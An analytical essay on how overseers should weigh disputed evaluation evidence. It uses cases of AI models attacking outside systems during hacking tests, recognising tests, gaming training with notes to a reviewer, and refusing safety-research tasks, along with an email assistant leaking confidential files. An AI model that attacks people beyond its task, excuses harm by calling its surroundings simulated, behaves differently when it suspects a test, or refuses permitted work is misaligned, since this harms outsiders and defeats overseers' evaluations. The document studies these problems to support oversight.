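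AISI's evidence for recognition is a correlation across models. In its 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of samples. The later Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, raised it much more often. When AISI asked the models what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 named alignment in 45% of its answers, and its successors named it more often. After reading transcripts from a separate experiment, the researchers thought recognition might explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. But a model that thinks more carefully about its situation might notice both that it is being tested and that an attack is wrong, so the correlation does not establish that recognition caused the drop in attacks.

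Evidence from the real incidents somewhat supports Anthropic's case. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and newer models the transcript of Mythos 5's attack up to the point where it committed to the malicious package, and let each take one more turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. The incident transcripts record contact with the real internet, so they contain fewer of the flaws that reveal a simulation. However, on the transcript of the research model that broke into strangers' systems, Opus 5 almost never held back. One turn is also a small sample of a model's behavior, and a model may judge another model's plan more harshly than its own.

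The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. In Anthropic's hacking scenarios, Opus 4.6 did severe harm in 21% of runs, Opus 4.7 in 22% and Sonnet 5 in 12%, all below the 31% and 33% of the newest models. Mythos 5, at 82%, looks like an exception to a fairly flat record, so the improvement may be smaller than it appears from the fall from 82%. There is better evidence of progress in a second set of scenarios, where the task could not be completed without probing or breaking out of a restricted environment. The rate there was 70% for Sonnet 4.6, 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

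### Experiments that could separate the explanations

If newer models misbehave less because they recognise the test, making it harder to recognise should bring the misbehaviour back. The simplest experiment is to make the test more realistic and measure how often models recognise it and how often they misbehave. AISI did some of the groundwork in an earlier project, described in *Investigating models for misalignment*. It built software that imitates a coding assistant's working environment, then ran summaries of tasks from its own staff's real use through it. Models could not reliably distinguish the resulting transcripts from the real ones.

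That result separates clues in the environment from clues in the task. The models could still distinguish AISI's alignment tests from ordinary work when asked to compare them, presumably because ordinary work seldom includes a tempting opportunity to do harm. Making the environment more realistic would not remove this clue. Researchers would need to put the opportunity in a task that looks routine, or find real tasks that already contain one.

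Researchers can also leave the test alone and change the model's activations. They give the model many examples of tests and of real use, and subtract the average activation for one group from the average for the other. The difference is a direction that should correspond to "this is a test". They then remove that direction while the model works through the scenario and count how often it misbehaves.

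Running the experiment on Opus 5 in AISI's scenarios would test both explanations. The attack rate should stay near 1% if better training is the whole explanation, and climb towards Mythos 5's 60% if recognition is. A rate in between would suggest that both contribute. Running the experiment on the two branches of Mythos 5 would be an even better test, because training is the only intended difference between them.

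Anthropic also tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. Suppressing representations linked to evaluation awareness made misbehaviour somewhat more common in some tests. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), by Tim Hua and colleagues, tests whether such an intervention can work. They trained a model to add certain notes to its code only when it thought it was being tested. Suppressing the representation linked to being tested made the model write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clue that it was being tested.

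A change in behaviour after such an intervention can have more than one explanation. Pushing activations far enough in any direction can damage a model, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same size and check that the model still does ordinary tasks properly. If behaviour doesn't change, the result is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the test in a way the intervention missed.

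In the hacking scenarios, the thoughts "this is an alignment test" and "these people are simulated" seem to have opposite effects on the model's behavior. Suppressing both could reduce attacks through one and increase them through the other, leaving the total unchanged. Researchers would have to build a separate direction for each thought. For example, they could use real hacking exercises as one of the groups, since these have fake targets but are not alignment tests.

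### A search for sabotage that found none

AISI's earlier project, reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, for example by introducing subtle bugs into software that oversees other models or by corrupting those models' training data. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research tasks, citing worries about the direction of the research, their involvement in their own training, or the scope of the changes.

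The null result is reasonable evidence that these models did not readily sabotage this kind of work under these conditions. The realistic setting strengthens that evidence because it gave the models fewer clues that they were in a test. But the refusals reduce the amount of evidence, since a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it secretly. An overseer therefore needs to know how many tasks each model carried out. The refusals are also a finding, because a company may find them inconvenient but can see and respond to them, unlike sabotage, which depends on going unnoticed.

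The result is weaker evidence about a cautious saboteur. AISI warns that its method might miss a sophisticated model that acts only when confident of success. If such a model recognised the safety tasks as tests, as the tested models could when asked, it would have had good reason to wait.

Anthropic tested the kind of reference model that Kaur recommends in another scenario, based on an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. A model that attacked at that rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing even ten independent runs without an attack, so the absence of attacks is good evidence that the ordinary models do not share this tendency. It is weaker evidence against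 other faults, such as a tendency to attack only when the model is sure nobody is checking.

The case study's result also does not carry over to later models. The Claude models AISI named were Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5, which all came before Mythos 5. Even if Mythos 5 had passed the same test, the result would have had little bearing on its attacks. In those attacks it pursued its assigned task far too aggressively, which a model can do without sabotaging the people it works for.

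## What should an overseer do when a record is genuine but its meaning is disputed?

Anthropic and AISI worked from the same transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks. Neither doubts that the transcripts are genuine, but they disagree about why later Claude models attack less. An overseer may have to approve or refuse a release long before anyone settles a disagreement like this.

An overseer can err by treating a secure record as conclusive. Checking hashes and signatures takes work and gives a clear answer, so an overseer can easily become just as confident about what the record means, even though nobody has checked that. The opposite error is to ignore a record as soon as somebody disputes its meaning. Almost anyone can quickly think of an innocent explanation for a transcript, and if that were enough to dismiss it, no test result could count against a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment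 and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar case. Automated monitors flagged some of the environments in which Claude models practise tasks during training, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

In both cases, nobody tests the rival explanations. A procedure that does so has seven steps:

1. Record what everyone accepts as genuine.
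2. Write down the exact proposition in dispute.
3. List the rival explanations of the record.
4. Ask what each explanation predicts.
5. Commission the test that best separates them.
6. Give the results to readers who do not know the expected answer.
7. Report a conclusion no stronger than the test allows.

### A dispute about leaked files

Suppose a developer plans to sell an AI assistant that handles companies' email, and a few customers are already trying it. An outside evaluator runs it 40 times in a simulated office with invented staff and clients. In every run an outsider writes to ask for a file that the staff would consider confidential, and in six runs (15%) the assistant sends it. In all six, its chain of thought describes the office as simulated. The developer argues that the assistant sent the files only because it knew nobody could be hurt. The evaluator thinks it would do the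 same to a real company, and a regulator has to decide what to do.

The regulator begins with a one-page statement for both sides to sign. In it, they agree that there were 40 runs and no others, that the evaluator used the release version with its normal settings, and that the transcripts are complete. Once they have signed, nobody needs to spend money on establishing provenance, and neither side can dispute the log after a later test goes badly unless new facts emerge. The statement also includes the question that remains open, whether the simulated office is enough like a customer's.

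The regulator replaces "The assistant is unsafe," which is too vague to test, with "In ordinary use, when an outsider asks for a confidential file, the release version will send it more than 1% of the time." The new claim is about what the assistant does, so the regulator can test it without settling what the assistant believes.

The regulator then lists three explanations:

- **Disbelief:** the assistant sends files only when it thinks the people are simulated.
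- **Compliance:** it sends files to anyone who asks, whatever it thinks of the office.
- **Unclear instructions:** nobody told it which files were confidential.

The developer favours disbelief as the explanation, and the evaluator favours compliance. After reading the prompt, one of the regulator's engineers suggested a third explanation, that the instructions were unclear. An overseer should look for explanations that neither side has proposed, because both may be wrong.

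The six remarks about a simulation support disbelief only weakly, because the assistant made the same remark in 34 of the 40 runs. If the remark had no connection with the leaks, all six leaks would still fall among those 34 runs about 35% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.35, or about 3.

People often skip this comparison, and Mythos 5 did too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 21% of its answers, the model argued that the maintainer it had attacked must be simulated because the project matched the theme of the exercise. The model had found the project by searching for that theme, so the project would have matched whether it was real or simulated. In 12%, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, although the year was 2026.

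The regulator now compares four possible tests:

| Explanation | Ask the assistant if the office is real | Repeat the original test 400 times | Make the office more realistic | State which files are confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | It says "simulated" | About 15% leak | Leaks nearly stop | About 15% leak |
| Compliance | It says "simulated" | About 15% leak | About 15% leak | About 15% leak |
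| Unclear instructions | It says "simulated" | About 15% leak | About 15% leak | Leaks nearly stop |

Questioning the assistant or repeating the original test would not help distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict the same result. The 400 repeats might look like the most rigorous option because they would measure the leak rate very precisely.

The regulator commissions 200 runs in a more realistic office, rebuilt from real staff's work on a closed network that no email can leave. It also commissions 200 runs in the original office with one added line identifying the confidential files. Before the runs start, both sides write down the results they expect and what would change their minds.

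In the realistic office, the assistant calls its surroundings simulated in only 10% of runs, down from 85% in the original test, so the extra realism worked. In the original test, it leaked in six of the 34 runs where it called its surroundings simulated, or about 18%. If disbelief explained the leaks, we would expect about four in the 200 realistic runs (200 × 10% × 18%). The assistant leaks in 26 (13%). With the added line about confidentiality, it leaks in four of 200 (2%).

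The developer can still reply that the assistant suspected a simulation without writing it down. That is possible, but it is a new claim that needs its own evidence, such as an experiment that suppresses the suspicion inside the model.

Two readers separately judge whether each of the 400 transcripts contains a leak, without knowing what either side predicted. The regulator's staff first remove the assistant's remarks about simulations and the added line about confidentiality. They also mix in 20 transcripts with known answers, including some in which the outsider was entitled to the file. The blinding is imperfect because the readers will probably notice that one office looks more realistic than the other. The readers can answer "can't tell", and the regulator reports those answers separately. Bousetouane's specification similarly requires AI judges to abstain when the evidence does not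 distinguish the alternatives.

The regulator can now report that the release version sent confidential files in 13% of runs in a realistic office, and that disbelief does not explain most of these leaks. It should be more careful about the added line, because four leaks in 200 runs are consistent with a true rate as high as 4.5%, well above the 1% in the proposition, and nobody has tried the line in the realistic office. Unclear instructions are the best of the three explanations, but the regulator can't yet say that clear instructions make the product safe.

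If later evidence changes the conclusion, the regulator should keep the old report available beside the new one. METR (2026), for example, published both the original and updated versions of its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences.

### Who has to prove what?

Whoever bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is not good enough. Before a release, the developer should usually bear it, because the developer has the model and the logs, can run another test more cheaply than anyone else, and will earn the profits. The Horizon prosecutions show what can happen when the burden falls on the other side. Sub-postmasters had to find faults in a system whose error reports they could not see.

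The main objection to putting the burden of proof on the developer is that nobody can prove a model will never leak a file. A regulator that demands proof of "safety" can therefore refuse every product forever, which harms the people who would have benefited. Small developers may also be unable to afford the tests. These are good reasons to require proof of a specific, measurable claim, such as a leak rate below 1%. They are weaker reasons to shift the burden to the regulator, which would then have to prove harm using records that the developer controls.

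The burden of proof can also shift during a dispute. Once the evaluator has produced six genuine leaks, the developer needs evidence of disbelief, not just the suggestion of it. If 10,000 companies already depended on the assistant, a regulator should need a stronger case to withdraw it than it would have needed to delay the launch, because withdrawal would itself cause harm.

How strong the case must be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose an action costs *c* and would prevent a loss *L* if the problem is real. The action is worth taking when the probability of a real problem is greater than *c*/*L*. With invented costs for the email assistant:

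| Action | Cost | Loss prevented if the problem is real | Take it if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the trial customers' assistants from sending files to outsiders while the tests run | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Postpone the full release and retrain the model | 300 | 600 | 50% |

Before the new tests, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the problem is real, and the evaluator thinks 60%. They disagree about what the transcripts mean, but both figures are above 5%, so both should accept the temporary block. The figures are on opposite sides of 50%, so they need the tests to settle whether to postpone the release.

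*The AI Evaluability Gap* recommends setting such thresholds before the evidence arrives, based on the stakes and how much worse one kind of error would be than the other. Otherwise each side will be tempted to choose the threshold that gives the answer it wants. If the evidence falls short, the overseer can postpone the decision, add other safeguards, or accept that nobody can yet justify it. The paper doesn't prescribe specific thresholds. It helps to write down the probability separately from how bad each error would be, so that people can see which of them they disagree about.

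Developers already act on disputed evidence when they would lose little by doing so. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The company took this as one of several signs that the model was learning to game its training, and discarded three days of training. After the July incidents, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models while it worked out why the attacks had happened.

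Bousetouane's specification has three possible recommendations (pass, review and block) and is cautious by default. A verdict from AI judges can send a model to review but cannot block it without other support, even if all the judges agree. Nobody releases a model under review until a person has decided, and an undecided result never counts as a pass. This avoids both treating a disputed finding as conclusive and ignoring it. A single sent file can be enough to block the model if code confirms that it was sent. That is reasonable for a claim that the assistant can leak files, but the regulator would still need the later tests to estimate how often it does.

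### Does misbehaviour count if the model says it is in a simulation?

The developer's argument that the model didn't believe its situation was real will come up often, because models increasingly say that their surroundings are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as "important evidence of alignment failures" even when a model says this, mainly because models said the same thing while attacking real people.

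Another reason to follow the advice is that attacks on outsiders were beyond the task's stated scope in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios, so a model that launched one was breaking its instructions whether or not the outsiders existed. If overseers discounted every run that contained the word "simulated", developers would also have less reason to correct a model that used the word as an excuse.

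Part of the case for caution comes from the same researchers. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. That is compatible with their advice, since important evidence can be hard to interpret, but it shows that the remarks can greatly affect how much a result proves. AISI asked readers to interpret the original incident "with caution and nuance", citing its own design choices and its use of configurations that were not commercially available.

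Anthropic also blames part of its models' behaviour on the prompts, which wrongly said that Claude had no internet access. It now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). A model that is wrongly told it has no access has a reason to think that whatever it reaches is fake, whereas an instruction still applies if somebody has left the network open.

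An overseer can treat misbehaviour in a simulation as good evidence of what the model does once it has dismissed the people around it as fake, but as poor evidence of how often the model will cause harm in use. The rate of harm also depends on how often the model dismisses real people as fake. Suppose a model attacks in half the cases where it calls its target simulated, and never otherwise. If it calls the target simulated in every test run, it will attack in 50% of them. If it says this in 0.76% of real tasks, the rate OpenAI found in its internal traffic, it will attack in 0.38% of them.

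That is much lower than 50%, but it is still 3,800 attacks per million tasks that offer an opportunity. OpenAI's figure may also be a poor guide to such tasks, because it covers all kinds of internal work, most of which probably gives little reason to question whether somebody is real.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long used them, and AI developers and regulators are starting to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* uses a common format that consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

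For the email assistant, the claim might be that it sends confidential files to outsiders less than 1% of the time. The evidence would be the signed transcripts, and the argument would have to explain why the assistant's behaviour in a simulated office is a good guide to how it would behave in a customer's office. A critic can then accept the transcripts as authentic evidence and still dispute their weight by challenging the argument that they support the claim.

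The paper's definition of evidence makes this separation harder to keep. It requires evidence to establish trustworthy facts that "lead directly to a claim", which combines a question about the record's origin and accuracy with a question about its weight. A genuine log that supports the claim only weakly would not count as evidence. In practice, people will label it "evidence" anyway, and a reader may assume that somebody has already checked how well it supports the claim.

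The paper's plan for reviewing safety cases has a similar problem. A "validator", run by a government body or an accredited outsider, would verify that evidence is authentic, check that the case is complete and consistent, and assess whether safeguards still work. A registry would then share the verified cases with other agencies. An official who finds a case in the registry could easily take "verified" to mean that the argument is sound, though the validator may have checked the signatures more thoroughly than the argument.

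An example in *The AI Evaluability Gap* shows why the labels should stay separate. Two hospitals use the same diagnostic AI, and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, recorded every time a doctor overruled it, and kept the records an outsider would need to check the results. The other let doctors use it when they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The paper concludes that the right decision depends on the "structure and provenance" of the evidence. Provenance matters, but a valid signature on the second hospital's figure would not show whether patients did better than they would have without the AI. The first hospital can show this because it has a comparison group.

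A simple remedy is to give every piece of evidence two entries. The first would record who checked its origin and how. The second would record who judged how well it supports the claim, which rival explanations they considered, and which objections remain open. The six leaks would then have a finished first entry and an unfinished second one, so a single label such as "validated" could not describe both.

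### What outside assessors can see and publish

An assessor can follow this procedure only with access to the records and, often, to the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The stated aim is to close the gap between what the company and evaluators know about its systems. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

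METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, shows how much a power to redact can matter. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say which findings depended on redacted material. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was able to state that, except where it said otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

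Nobody seems to have doubted that the records METR saw were genuine, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. The published figures are also open to interpretation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR's main analysis found Anthropic's scores on a broad index of AI ability had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. More precise scores would narrow the confidence interval but might not show which assumption is right.

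Anthropic and METR also described similar evidence differently. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said the speed-up plausibly exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the question was.

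Redaction is a bigger obstacle to settling what a record means than to settling whether it is authentic. A published hash can protect the integrity of a secret document, but outsiders cannot judge how strongly the document supports a conclusion without reading it. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

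Access to records also doesn't give an overseer the power to order a test. For the November assessment, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. For disputes like the one about the email assistant, the most useful addition to METR's access would be a right to have a specified test run within a fixed time, and to publish any refusal by the company.

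### Do courtroom rules belong here?

Much of the law of evidence exists to stop jurors from giving weak evidence too much weight. Overseers have no jury and are often specialists, and they can read the whole log and revise their conclusions later. A court must usually decide on the evidence the parties bring, but a regulator that finds the evidence unclear can order more runs. On this view, rules such as *Daubert* solve a problem that overseers do not have.

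The objection is right about excluding evidence. A judge might keep a doubtful expert away from a jury, but an overseer can read the expert's report and give it little weight. The objection is also right about the low standard for authenticity. That standard makes sense when a jury will examine the item later, but an overseer who will make the final decision can ask for better proof.

But the distinction between genuineness and weight doesn't depend on having a jury. Historians and archivists make it too, because a genuine document can mislead any reader. Specialists are also easier to sway than the objection assumes. New context changed the fingerprint examiners' verdicts, and judges can be swayed too. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave judges hypothetical cases containing information they were supposed to disregard.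 The judges ignored an improperly obtained confession, but other forbidden material, such as a client's private conversation with a lawyer, influenced their decisions.

New tests cannot settle every dispute either. A replay of the attack on the open-source maintainer may differ from the original in ways that matter. A developer may refuse the test, or the model may recognise that it is being tested.

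The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham went further than the objection and wanted to remove most exclusionary rules from courts as well. In *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827), he argued that a court which excludes evidence excludes justice. English courts refused to hear many witnesses who had a stake in the case, including the parties themselves, because they might lie. Bentham replied that a judge could allow for a motive to lie when weighing the testimony, whereas silencing the witness was certain to lose whatever truth they had to tell. He would have excluded evidence only when hearing it caused too much expense, delay or distress. He also opposed fixed rules about how much each kind of evidence should count. Scholars call his position free proof. Parliament later abolished most of the bars on witnesses he had attacked.

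His argument applies well to AI oversight. An overseer who excluded unsigned transcripts would ignore the leaked record of a model switching off its monitoring, which might be the only warning anyone gets. Excluding chains of thought because they can mislead would also discard the passages in which Mythos 5 noticed signs of a real network.

One reply is that excluding evidence changes what parties bring. Dale Nance argued in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988) that many rules of evidence push parties to present the best evidence they reasonably can. If a court will not accept a summary when the originals are available, the parties will produce the originals. An overseer could likewise refuse to consider a published score until the developer hands over the transcripts. Bentham would probably accept the score but count the missing transcripts against the developer. That can work just as well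 if the overseer really does it, but a firm rule is harder to relax when a launch date is close.

Frederick Schauer argued in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law* (2006) that rules can help expert decision-makers too, if they tend to make the same mistake whenever they judge case by case. An overseer who always gives signed logs slightly too much weight will not correct this by judging each log without a rule.

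Bentham's position is compatible with rules about the order in which people see evidence. In the dispute about the email assistant, the two readers did not see the model's remarks about simulations, but the regulator kept those remarks and can show them to the readers after they write down their answers. If a reader then changes a verdict, the regulator has both versions and can ask the reader what in the remarks justified the change.
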